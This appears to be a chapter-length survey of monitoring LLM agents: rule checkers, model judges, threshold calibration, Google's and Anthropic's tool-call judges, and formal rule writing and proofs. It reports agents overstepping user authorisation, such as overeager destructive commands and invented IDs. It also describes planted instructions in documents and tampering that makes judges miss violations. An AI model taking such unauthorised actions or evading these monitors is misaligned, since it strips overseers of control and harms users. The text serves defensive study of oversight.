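Even with the full history and the origin of every value, a checker can't always tell a harmful task from a harmless one. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *NEXUS* with a checker that examines an agent's plan before it runs. The checker applies nine fixed rules, such as those on permissions and deletions, and scans the arguments for things like passwords. A small statistical model adds a risk score. The checker then allows the plan, blocks it, asks the user or sends it back for revision.

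The checker did well when the danger was visible in the plan. In a test with planted instructions, it stopped every harmful plan and allowed 99% of the harmless ones. On AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful requests with harmless ones, its F1 score was only 0.591. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of harmful cases a checker catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The paired requests often use the same tools, so the plans look the same and only the purpose differs. The risk score didn't help with these pairs because it uses the same features of the plan.

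The risk score was more useful for choosing a response. On the researchers' own 128 test cases, the rules alone chose correctly among the four responses 36.7% of the time, and adding the score raised this to 64.1%. Hossain and colleagues conclude that cases like those in AgentHarm may need a safeguard that considers the request and its intent. If the assistant pays a plumber 180 dollars, everything these checkers examine can be the same whether the plumber fixed the boiler or never came.

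### How a systematic review grades the evidence

To judge how far to trust results like these, Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 for work on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for language-model agents. They screened 71 records, read 47 papers in full and kept 38. They rated 6 of the 38 at low risk of bias, 14 at moderate risk, including AgentSpec, and 12 at high risk. They didn't rate the other 6, which were surveys or background works.

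They then graded nine of the field's main claims with GRADE, a scheme from medical research. Each claim started at "High" and lost a level for each of four problems: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions far from real use, and too little data. Two claims ended at "Moderate" and seven at "Very Low", the bottom grade, meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The two "Moderate" claims, neither of which concerns enforcement, are that no agent scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark and that models usually write formal rules with correct grammar.

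The review has weaknesses, which Dantas and colleagues acknowledge. One person did the original screening. In September, three of the authors repeated the search and agreed well on what to include, but the repeat returned only 13 of the 38 studies and found ten eligible papers that the first search had missed. The review is therefore a fair but incomplete sample of the field.

The claim that rule checkers achieve 100% conformance in closed domains (settings with a fixed set of tools and rules) received a rating of "Very Low". It rests on Agent-C and AgentSpec, and lost a level for every problem except conflicting results. That rating may be too low for Agent-C, since Kamath and colleagues published their code, tested several families of models and repeated their runs. A proof also supports their figure, so another team using the same rules should also get 100%, though a team that judged the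 agents against the original written policy might not.

The grade looks about right for AgentSpec. Wang and colleagues reported perfect results for their household robot and their self-driving car. When Kamath and colleagues wrote AgentSpec rules for customer service, the open-weight models followed the policy 82.3% of the time. Kamath and colleagues were testing AgentSpec as a competitor to their own system, and may have written weaker rules than its inventors would have. But most companies that adopt a rule checker will also write rules for a system they didn't build.

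## Monitors that rely on another model's judgement

To enforce the assistant's rule about personal data, a program can search emails for text with a fixed form, such as phone numbers, but this won't catch "Priya is out again this week." If the developer adds a search for names, the program will also block "Priya is chairing the meeting on Thursday." Whether a sentence breaks the rule depends on what it reveals about Priya, and nobody can list every way a sentence might reveal personal data.

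For rules like this, developers use a *judge*, a model that decides whether a proposed action breaks a rule. Catching the harmful requests that got past Hossain and colleagues' checker may also require a judge. Ray's theorem doesn't cover a judge's mistakes, so developers need to know how often the judge is wrong.

### From a score to a decision

Some judges answer yes or no. Others give a score, and the developer chooses a threshold that turns it into a decision. Ray asks each judge to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely a proposed action is to violate a safety, security, privacy, authorisation or financial-control policy, and divides the answer by 100. If *s* is the score and *θ* the threshold, the monitor blocks the action when

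*s* ≥ *θ*

If the email about Priya's absence scores 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 blocks it and a threshold of 0.7 lets it through. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false blocks.

A judge may be consistently too strict or too lenient, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean the email has a 60% chance of breaking the rule. To learn how well a threshold separates violations from permitted actions, the developer has to test the judge on actions that people have already labelled.

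### The best possible curve

Suppose a judge's scores on labelled emails fall into three bands:

| Score | Share of violations | Share of permitted emails |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 5% |
| Middle | 30% | 15% |
| Low | 10% | 80% |

Blocking only high-scoring emails misses 40% of violations and blocks 5% of permitted emails. Blocking the middle band as well cuts misses to 10% but raises false blocks to 20%. The monitor can also block a random half of the middle band, which gives 25% misses and 12.5% false blocks. Plotting these pairs gives a curve of misses against false blocks, a version of the ROC curve.

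Blocking the highest scores first is the best way to use these scores. In the high band, blocking catches 12 percentage points of violations for each percentage point of false blocks. That ratio falls to 2 in the middle band and one eighth in the low band. A rule that spared some high scores and blocked low ones instead would make more false blocks to catch the same share of violations. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved the general result in 1933. For any given miss rate, a monitor makes the fewest false blocks by blocking cases in order of this ratio, highest first.

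So a wrapper, which is software that further processes the judge's score, can't beat the best curve for that score. A different model reading the same email might, because the original judge may have used the text poorly. But the text also has a best curve, and no judge or group of judges can beat it without more information. If an email mentions "Priya's Thursday appointment" and gives no hint whether she is seeing a doctor or a plumber, a better model won't be able to tell either.

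More information, such as Priya's calendar, can improve the curve for the best possible judge and never makes it worse. A real model, however, may do worse when it has more to read.

Even a good judge can block many permitted actions when it is set to miss few violations. Ray simulated a judge that would score a random violation above a random permitted action about 96% of the time. When its threshold is set to miss 10% of violations, it blocks 11% of permitted actions. Lowering the miss rate to 5% raises that share to 20%, and lowering it to 1% raises it to 43%.

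### When violations are rare

Suppose an assistant makes 100,000 tool calls, of which 100 break a rule. A judge model that misses 10% of violations and wrongly blocks 2% of permitted calls will stop 90 of the violations and 1,998 of the permitted calls, so only about 4% of the 2,088 blocked calls broke the rule.

In general, if *q* is the share of calls that break the rule, *β* the miss rate and *α* the false-block rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

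*q*(1 − *β*) / (*q*(1 − *β*) + (1 − *q*)*α*)

Even a judge that caught every violation would be right in fewer than 5% of its blocks if its false-block rate stayed the same. For half the blocks to be correct, the false-block rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.09%.

Whether 1,998 false blocks are too many depends on what happens after each one. A developer may accept them to stop 90 leaks if the agent only has to reword an email. But if a person has to review every block, they will read about 22 harmless calls for each violation and may stop reading carefully.

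The ten missed violations are hard to count because they are hidden among 97,912 allowed calls, at a rate of about one in 9,800. A developer can find the false blocks by reading the blocked calls, but could read thousands of allowed calls without finding a miss. Developers therefore need a separate collection of known violations to measure misses.

### Calibrating for a maximum miss rate

With such a collection, a developer can choose a threshold that keeps the miss rate below a target *τ*. Ray uses a method called conformal risk control:

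1. Collect *n* actions that break the rule and have the judge score them.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate (*n* + 1)*τ* and round it down to a whole number *k*.
4. Use the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold. If *k* is 0, block everything.

With 99 violations and a target of 5%, *k* is 5, so the fifth-lowest score becomes the threshold. If a new violation is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the old scores. The monitor misses it only if it falls in one of the five positions below the threshold, so the probability of a miss is at most 5%.

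The method works with any judge, even a bad one, and with any distribution of scores, but it assumes that the collected violations are interchangeable with those the monitor will face. A threshold set using emails that contain phone numbers will work poorly on emails that hint at an illness. The assumption also fails when somebody tampers with the text the judge reads. Ray found that such tampering could make a judge miss substantially more violations, and a threshold calibrated on ordinary violations doesn't allow for this.

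The guarantee holds on average over all the collections the developer might have gathered. With 99 violations and a 5% target, there is about a 44% chance that the threshold's true miss rate is above 5%, though usually not by much. The guarantee also does not limit false blocks.

The method blocks everything when the developer has too few example violations. With 18 violations and a 5% target, (*n* + 1)*τ* is 0.95, which rounds down to 0. To avoid this, a developer needs at least 19 violations for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target.

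Long tasks need far more labelled violations. A limit of 0.01% per step keeps the risk of a 100-step run below 1%, but calibrating to that limit requires at least 9,999 of them. A developer can instead calibrate on whole runs, counting a run as a failure if any violation gets through. Then 99 recorded runs may be enough for the same 1% target. But those runs have to be representative of future ones, and blocking an action can change what an agent does next, as Ray's reruns of full tasks confirmed.

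### A test of 23 judges

Ray gave 23 judges the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions. Of these, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were instructions that attackers plant. The judges included open-weight models, commercial models and models built as safety filters.

Ray compared the judges by the probability that each would score a random violation above a random permitted item, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. The 23 judges ranged from 66% to 86%, all below the simulated judge. Larger models didn't consistently do better, though the test was too small to detect modest differences.

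Ray then repeatedly split the items in half, set each judge's threshold on one half and tested it on the other. With a target miss rate of 5%, all 23 judges blocked everything. At 10%, Google's Gemma 2 9B missed only 1.0% of violations but falsely blocked 78% of the ordinary requests. At 20%, it missed 13.8% of violations, but the true rate could have been as high as 26%.

The 5% result is due to the small size of the test. The method needs 19 violations, and half of 35 is only 17 or 18, so it would have blocked everything even with an excellent judge. At 10%, *k* is 1, so the lowest-scoring planted instruction sets the threshold. If that instruction looks harmless, most ordinary requests will score above it.

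Some of the planted instructions probably looked harmless. The judges read only the instructions, with no tool calls or earlier conversation, so they often couldn't tell whether a user or an attacker had written them, and the labels depended entirely on who had. The results therefore don't show how often these judges would stop a working agent by mistake.

The results were much better on 60 hand-picked tool calls. With a 10% miss target, a 7-billion-parameter model missed 6.4% of violations on average and falsely blocked 3% of permitted calls. A half-billion-parameter model still had to block everything. The sample was small, and these calls were probably easier to judge than most real ones.

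A safety filter that works for one kind of rule may do poorly on another. Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to recognise harmful content, caught 85% of violations among the 60 tool calls but only 54% of AgentDojo's planted instructions, with about 10% false blocks in both cases. A company should therefore test a judge on violations of its own rules.

### Whether judges notice who gave an instruction

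Ray separately tested whether judges use the source of an instruction when they can see it. The test used 123 tool calls from AgentDojo, each with two versions of the context. In one, the instruction behind the call came from the user and some other text came from a tool. The other swapped the two texts, so the instruction came from the tool and the other text came from the user. The call and all the wording stayed the same, so only the source showed whether the user had authorised the call.

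| Size of judge, in parameters | Unauthorised version scored higher | Same score | Authorised version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0 | 123 | 0 |
| 3 billion | 15 | 108 | 0 |
| 7 billion | 116 | 6 | 1 |

The smallest model ignored the source completely, while the largest almost always took it into account. All three are small by current standards, so a modern commercial judge can probably do this too. However, the test counts any difference in score, so a judge passes if it rates the authorised version 0.2 and the unauthorised one 0.3. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would allow both.

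### Google's semantic governance policies

Google sells a judge of this kind to companies that run agents on its cloud. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the product was in preview in November 2026. A company writes its rules in plain English, and each rule can cover a whole agent or a single tool.

According to Google Cloud's *Overview*, a gateway outside the agent intercepts each tool call that the agent's model proposes. A judge model then checks the call against the company's rules and the user's request, using the conversation so far and the list of available tools. If the call fails either check, the gateway removes it and sends the agent a denial with the reason.

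Pogorelec describes Google's example, a finance team's agent that can read files, send email and delete drafts. Its one rule is that quarterly results may go only to company addresses until the earnings announcement. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. Later, a planning document contains hidden instructions to delete some drafts. The rule doesn't cover deletion, but the judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

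The judge can apply such a rule no matter how the agent words the results, which a list of forbidden words could not do. But it needs the relevant facts, and it decides from the agent's instructions, the conversation and the rules. Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat therefore advises companies to put the date of the earnings announcement in the agent's instructions.

In another of Google's examples, a rule against automatically refunding more than $75 stops a refund of $89. A rule checker would be better here, since it can compare two numbers without error. Using a judge means the company doesn't have to write code, but Sehrawat warns that the judge's verdicts may vary. A judge would be even less suitable for the daily transfer cap, because it would have to find the day's earlier transfers in the conversation and add them up correctly.

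The wording of a rule also affects the monitor's verdict. Google Cloud recommends specific limits and complete sentences, and advises against phrases like "try to avoid". Constraints given to an agent as instructions benefit from the same careful wording, because a model has to interpret the text in both cases.

Google's judge can also miss calls because it doesn't check streamed responses, which many applications display piece by piece as the model writes them. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* therefore requires agents to call their models without streaming, and its sample configuration fails closed.

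Google's documentation gives no error rates. A company can run the judge in a trial mode that records verdicts without enforcing them, and Sehrawat recommends doing this first. The trial will reveal false blocks fairly quickly, but the company will probably have to plant some violations to measure how many the judge misses.

### Anthropic's auto mode

Anthropic has published error rates for the judge in Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most requests for the user's permission. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the judge checks shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, but not file reads or edits to project files. The judge applies more than twenty default rules, including rules against mass deletion and sending internal data outside, and also considers what the user has authorised.

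The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from using them to persuade the judge to approve an action. Leaving out tool results keeps most planted instructions away from the judge, so it rarely has to identify their source. But the judge can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent proposes cancelling job "abc123" and the user never named it, the judge can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

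Anthropic also tried giving the judge the explanations and tool results, but the judge then did worse on a test set of overeager actions. So more information can make a real judge worse, even though it can't hurt an ideal one. Given only the tool calls, the judge missed the fewest violations but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The judge works in two stages. A fast stage answers yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reads the same text again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic measured the results on real calls by its employees, on real overeager actions from their sessions, and on synthetic attempts to leak data:

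| | False blocks, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the mistaken flags, but also about 11% of the correct flags on overeager actions. If 100 of 100,000 calls were violations, the fast stage alone would stop about 93 violations and 8,490 permitted calls. Both stages together would stop 83 violations and about 400 permitted calls, so roughly one block in six would be correct instead of one in ninety. Most programmers would probably prefer using both stages, though an administrator of a production database might not.

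The false-block rate is much better established than the 17% miss rate, which is based on only 52 actions. The true miss rate for actions like these could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The miss rate may also be very different for other kinds of action, since besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside stress test with an 81% miss rate.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwriting the project's history. Changes to the judge's prompt haven't fixed this without drawbacks that outweighed the benefits. The judge makes much the same mistake as an agent that reads a permission too broadly.

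Authorisation gets harder to judge when Claude hands part of a task to another agent. To that agent's judge, Claude's instructions look like a user's request, so anything Claude asks for seems authorised. Anthropic therefore has the judge check the task when Claude hands it over, while the user's original request is still available for comparison.

Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change partly with data from real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is encouraging, but users chose their own mode, so the sessions with manual approval may have involved riskier work.

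### Combining several checks

A developer might hope to catch more violations by adding another judge and blocking whenever either one objects. How much this helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. For two judges that each have 10% misses and 2% false blocks, the possibilities are:

| How the errors fall | Violations missed | Permitted calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0% | 4% |
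| They are independent | 1% | 3.96% |
| They always coincide | 10% | 2% |

If the errors are independent, the extra judge prevents nine out of ten misses and nearly doubles the false blocks. If they always coincide, it changes nothing. Ray gives the general limits for two judges with miss rates *β*₁ and *β*₂ and false-block rates *α*₁ and *α*₂:

max(0, *β*₁ + *β*₂ − 1) ≤ misses ≤ min(*β*₁, *β*₂)

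max(*α*₁, *α*₂) ≤ false blocks ≤ min(1, *α*₁ + *α*₂)

A monitor with two judges can block an action only when both object. This reduces false blocks but lets through more actions that should be blocked. Auto mode's two stages work this way.

Judges that are given the same text and lack the same facts will tend to make the same errors. When Ray averaged the scores of three judges in the AgentDojo test, the average ranked violations above permitted items 83.9% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the best of the three alone. This small gain could be due to chance.

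Anthropic's comparison of its judge with human reviewers allows a direct check of whether errors coincide. A research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The judge assessed the same commands:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Judge allowed it | 6 | 110 |

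The judge stopped 89% of the commands and the testers 13.6%. Of the 116 commands the judge missed, the testers also missed 110. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have missed about 100 of them. The testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the judge blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Adding their review to the judge's would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

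These testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than an engineer whose own database was at risk. They also got worse with repetition, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic doesn't report how often they rejected harmless commands. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

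A check that uses different information from the judge is more likely to catch what the judge misses. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, auto mode now gives its judge the current state of the project's files, which the command doesn't reveal. The assistant's transfer cap depends on a running total and a clock, so an email that misleads the judge about personal data doesn't change how much money the assistant can send.

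## Writing rules for open-ended tool use

Someone has to specify what a monitor should forbid, whether it applies exact rules or relies on a judge. For the water tank, this took four lines of logic, because the valve can only open or close and one number, the water level, shows whether something has gone wrong. But an agent with a shell (a tool that runs any command the agent writes), a browser or a code interpreter can take an unlimited number of actions, and it can reach the same result in many ways. For example, it can destroy a file by deleting it, overwriting it, or writing a program that will delete it next week.

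### One rule written three ways

Suppose a company tells its programming agent, "Do not delete production data," meaning the data its live service uses. A developer could write this as a rule about command names that blocks `rm`, `DELETE` and `DROP`, the usual commands for deleting files, database records and whole tables. The developer could also write a rule about resources, which blocks every change to the production database, or a rule about effects, which blocks anything that would make a production record unrecoverable.

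| Action | Rule on command names | Rule on resources | Rule on effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the agent's own temporary file with `rm` | Wrongly blocks | Allows | Allows |
| Empty the production customer table with `TRUNCATE` | Misses | Blocks | Blocks |
| Add a new order to the production database | Allows | Wrongly blocks | Allows |
| Tell a separate clean-up service to erase old production records tomorrow | Misses | Misses | Blocks, if the monitor can predict the result |
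| Permanently delete a customer's record because the customer asked | Wrongly blocks | Wrongly blocks | Wrongly blocks |

A rule that blocks commands by name is the easiest to write, and it will stop many accidents. It can't be complete, because no list can include programs the agent hasn't written yet. Permitting only listed commands is safer, but if Python is on the list, the agent can do whatever a Python program can do.

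A rule against writing to production resources works however the agent words its command, and the database can enforce it if the agent has only a read-only key. It is usually a good first rule. But it blocks a lot of ordinary work, and someone has to keep track of everything that counts as production, including any other service with its own access to the data.

The rule on effects comes closest to what the company means. To apply it, a monitor has to know what an action will do before it runs, and no program can work this out for every possible script. The developer can test the script on a copy of the data first, but this only works if the copy is similar enough to the real data and the script behaves the same way on both runs. It is often easier to change the storage so that deleted records stay recoverable for 30 days, and to prevent the agent from shortening that period.

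### When the purpose decides

All three rules fail on the customer who asked for a deletion, because the call would be identical if nobody had asked. *Sapien* (2026) describes the same problem with a `send_money` call, which may be a proper refund but is theft if the user only wanted a summary of their inbox. A fixed rule can't block the theft without also blocking the refund.

One response is to write a separate policy for each purpose. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) attaches a set of possible user intentions to each function of an application, along with a fallback for requests that match none of them. This suits an application with a few well-understood functions, but nobody can list every reason for running a shell command.

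A monitor also needs to know more than the purpose. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) requires it to establish four things at every step: who gave the command, whether the overall task is permitted, whether this action serves the task, and whether information stays within its proper limits. If the assistant pays the right plumber the right amount but copies another customer's address into the payment note, only the check on information would catch the mistake. A rule that restricts which destinations an agent can contact would miss it because, as *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) points out, such a rule can't stop the agent from sharing too much with an approved destination.

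### Where a rule goes wrong

A rule checker gives the same answer every time, but "determinism is not the same as correctness", as *ToolGuardian* (2026) puts it. When a check meant to protect production data allows a deletion, the developer must find out which of four things went wrong, because the remedies differ.

The requirement may be incomplete. If the company never mentioned backups, the agent can delete them without breaking the rule. Even a perfect translation of the rule into code won't prevent this, so somebody who knows the business has to notice the gap.

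The translation may be wrong even when the requirement is clear. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) gives the example of a hospital rule about "the assigned nurse" that a language model turns into code granting access to every nurse. The code runs without errors, so to catch the mistake the developer has to compare the code with the original sentence or test it on a nurse who wasn't assigned.

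The monitor may lack a fact that the rule depends on. In Gray Swan's build-cache scenario, a request to delete a file doesn't show whether another team is using it. *ActGov* (2026) has a model write policies using only structured facts with a limited set of values, such as the type of action or resource. This restriction makes it harder to write a rule that silently relies on a missing fact, though it doesn't supply the fact.

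Finally, rules can conflict or go out of date. The rule that the assistant must confirm payments conflicts with the rule that it must send nothing after a revocation. A list of production servers goes out of date when an engineer moves the customer database to a new machine, even though every test of the rule still passes.

### Translating English into a formal language

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for safe agents. Their main evidence is that only 24.8% to 34.2% of a language model's translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested models on the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL problem lists objects, their starting state and a goal, and a program called a planner then searches for actions that reach the goal.

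The same problem can have many correct descriptions in PDDL, so comparing a model's text with a reference answer word for word would reject good translations. Zuo and colleagues instead turn each description into a graph of objects and the facts connecting them. They add any facts that the goal implies without stating, then check whether the two graphs have the same structure. They prove that the graphs match if and only if the two problems are equivalent.

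The tests used three simple worlds, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The 34.2% figure is for a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B with extra training on the task. Many errors occurred because the models added object types that the definitions in their prompt didn't use, probably because other published versions of these worlds do.

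These results are out of date. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, ran newer models on about 60 problems from the same three worlds, with and without a worked example in the prompt:

| Model | Right meaning, no example | Right meaning, one example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

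The models could revise their answers up to twice, but the two stronger ones got at least 93% right on the first attempt. Even with no errors on 60 problems, the true error rate could be as high as about 5%.

Problems involving numbers and time are harder to assess. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 matched the reference exactly in only 7% to 25% of these problems, although Rosa and colleagues' automatic checks accepted at least 93% of the answers. Exact matching rejects correct answers that take a different form, so the true rate of correct translations is probably well above 25%. The automatic checks are also unreliable. They include a review by a language model, and when the researchers examined 24 of these reviews by hand, they found that the model had accepted 3 wrong translations and rejected 8 right ones.

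Most of these descriptions were already structured much like PDDL, but company policies rarely are. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 informal goals from employees of their video game testing company. People who had never used PDDL wrote more than half of them. Six models from 2025 translated between 92% and 96% of the goals correctly.

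Of the 90 goals, 45 were impossible to express with the available definitions, and the models were supposed to report this. Each model still wrote formal versions of two to four of these goals. This had happened often with an earlier prompt, until the researchers listed reasons why a goal might be impossible to express. The mistake is particularly bad for a safety rule, because a developer who asks for a check on personal data may get one that searches for phone numbers, with no warning that it covers only part of the rule.

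A missing restriction is also harder to notice than a missing part of a planning goal. If a model leaves out part of a goal, the planner may produce a visibly wrong plan, but if the model leaves out a condition on a permission, everything seems to work. In the baseline that *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* tested, 60% of the policies that depended on who owned a record lacked the ownership condition, and 44% of those that depended on a status lacked the status condition. All the policies with missing conditions gave access to people who shouldn't have had it.

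### Rules written by models

Wang and colleagues tested how well OpenAI's o1 could write rules for AgentSpec. They gave it a description of each agent and its tools, along with three sample rules. For the coding agent and the household robot, they also gave it a tenth of the risky cases and tested the rules on the rest. The rules stopped 87.26% of the risky code.

For the robot, the paper reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. Precision is the share of blocks that were correct, and recall is the share of hazards that the rules caught. In a test with 100 hazards and the same mix of tasks, the rules would catch 71 hazards, miss 29 and wrongly block about 3 safe actions. But elsewhere the paper describes 95.56% as the share of hazardous cases stopped, which is recall, so one of the two descriptions must be wrong. Depending on which is correct, the rules miss about 29% or about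 4% of hazards.

o1's mistakes are more informative than the totals. When the examples listed certain configuration files as sensitive, o1 protected those files but not similar ones. One guideline prohibited the robot from pouring liquids "to prevent unsafe results", and o1 banned all pouring, even onto houseplants. It also missed the danger of putting a kettle full of wine on a hot stove. A stronger model would probably protect more files, but it would still have to guess what the pouring guideline's author wanted.

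For the self-driving car, o1 wrote its rules without example cases. They prevented law-breaking in 5 of 8 scenarios, while the hand-written rules prevented it in all 8. Two of the three failures involved traffic lights. In the third, o1's rule applied the speed limit for fog and rain only to the fast lane. Some of the successful rules were crude. One made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule adjusted the distances for following and overtaking.

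A company can also have a model turn its existing policy documents into checks. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use one model to write the rules and another to criticise them. On MedAgentBench, a medical benchmark, the generated rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded rules. Individual rules may still be wrong, but an expert can review them once, and the company can then use them for every task.

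Rules written for a single task, like Progent's, are harder to review. Conseca, the system in *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), also has a model write a policy from the user's request and some trusted context. *Sapien* works similarly. Both systems can allow `send_money` when the user requests a refund and disallow it when the user requests an inbox summary.

One model can help restrict another because it writes the policy before the agent opens any emails or web pages. An attacker's instructions therefore have much less chance of influencing the policy. This offers less protection against an ambiguous request. If a user asks an agent to "clear out the old accounts", meaning to archive them, both models may interpret this as a request to delete them, and the policy will then permit the deletion.

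### Proving that the code matches the rule

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, add a mathematical proof to model-written checks. A developer describes the agent and writes a request in English, and the system then goes through these steps:

1. A model writes a Python function that decides whether to allow an action, along with formal conditions that the function must meet.
2. Another step looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. If no user is available, a model chooses the most plausible reading.
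3. A model writes tests, and the system revises the function until it passes them or reaches a limit on attempts.
4. A program called a verifier tries to prove that the function meets the conditions for every possible input. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and tries again.
5. While the agent works, a model extracts the relevant facts from the agent's text, and the function decides whether to allow the action.

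The conditions in step 4 take the form

{*C*pre} *p* {*C*post}

which means that if *C*pre holds before the function *p* runs, *C*post holds afterwards. For the transfer cap, *C*pre could be that the amounts are not negative, and *C*post that whenever the function answers "allow", today's total plus the new transfer is at most 500 dollars. Tests can check this for a few hundred amounts, whereas a proof covers all of them.

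But if the model writes 5,000 instead of 500 in both the function and the condition, the proof will still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on a user checking the conditions by hand. It also depends on the facts the model extracts in step 5. In an example from their prompt, an agent is about to email "alex@example.com and Dona Jhonson", and the extracted list of recipients includes "dona@example.com", an address that appears nowhere in the text. A function that checks for company addresses would then give a correct answer about an invented address.

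The researchers tested VeriGuard on ASB, the benchmark of attacks on agents that Shi and colleagues also used. Without a defence, between 50% and 64% of attacks succeeded on average, depending on the agent's model. VeriGuard stopped all of them, but so did a simpler guardrail, a model that received the same information and judged each action directly. The difference was in how many of the users' tasks the agents completed while under attack:

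| Agent's model | No defence | Model as judge | VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.1% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.0% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

The apparent advantage of verified code may have little to do with the proofs. When VeriGuard only blocked forbidden actions, the agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 38.1% of its tasks, slightly fewer than with the judge. The 63.3% comes from a version that also told the agent which policy it had broken and asked for a new plan. In a separate test of the components, the first draft of the policy cut successful attacks from 53.5% to about 10%. Later checks brought them to zero before the proof step, so the benchmark could not measure what the proofs add.

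VeriGuard also made no mistakes on a benchmark of access to hospital databases. On rules about what particular users may do on websites, it caught 99% to 100% of violations, and 5% to 9% of its blocks were wrong.

### Checking the rules themselves

A developer with 50 rules would like a program to check them for mistakes before they take effect. One of the most basic checks is whether the rules ever forbid anything, since a set that never does is probably broken. Ray proves that no program can answer this question for every set of rules in a sufficiently rich language.

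If the language has even two counters that rules can raise, lower and test for zero, no checker can always tell whether a set of rules ever forbids anything. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that a machine with two such counters can carry out any computation, given enough time. Someone could therefore write rules that use the counters to imitate a chosen program step by step and forbid an action only if that program finishes. A checker that could always tell whether such rules ever forbid anything could also tell whether any given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

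A monitor can still enforce the rules, because it only has to update two numbers at each step. A checker can still analyse many useful sets of rules, as long as it is allowed to sometimes stop without an answer.

Ray also describes a restricted language in which a program can always find the answer. Its counters only go up, each rule compares one counter with a fixed number, and a rule about one recipient can't use another recipient's counter. The daily cap fits these limits. Once the total for a recipient passes 500 dollars, the exact amount no longer matters, so in whole dollars the checker needs to consider only the totals from 0 to 500 and "more than 500". Because recipients don't affect each other, it only has to examine one of them. This leaves a finite number of cases to search. The memory required grows at most polynomially with the size of the rules, though the search can still take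 a long time.

The restricted language can express spending caps, quotas, revocation, and rules that require a login before access. It can't express a cap on net payments, because a refund would lower the total. It also can't express a rule that the plumber must never receive more than the electrician, because that requires comparing two counters. Ray notes that allowing such comparisons can bring back the full difficulty, even if the counters only go up.

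Checking that the rules forbid something is a weak test, since a rule that blocks only transfers of exactly seven dollars would pass. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, rejects or repairs rules that contradict each other, contain conditions no value could meet, or refer to arguments that the tool doesn't have. It also has the model extract the rules several times and takes a majority vote. These checks can't detect a rule that makes sense but isn't what the company wanted.

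### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof from single tool calls to everything a powerful AI system does. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose building systems from three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of a violation.

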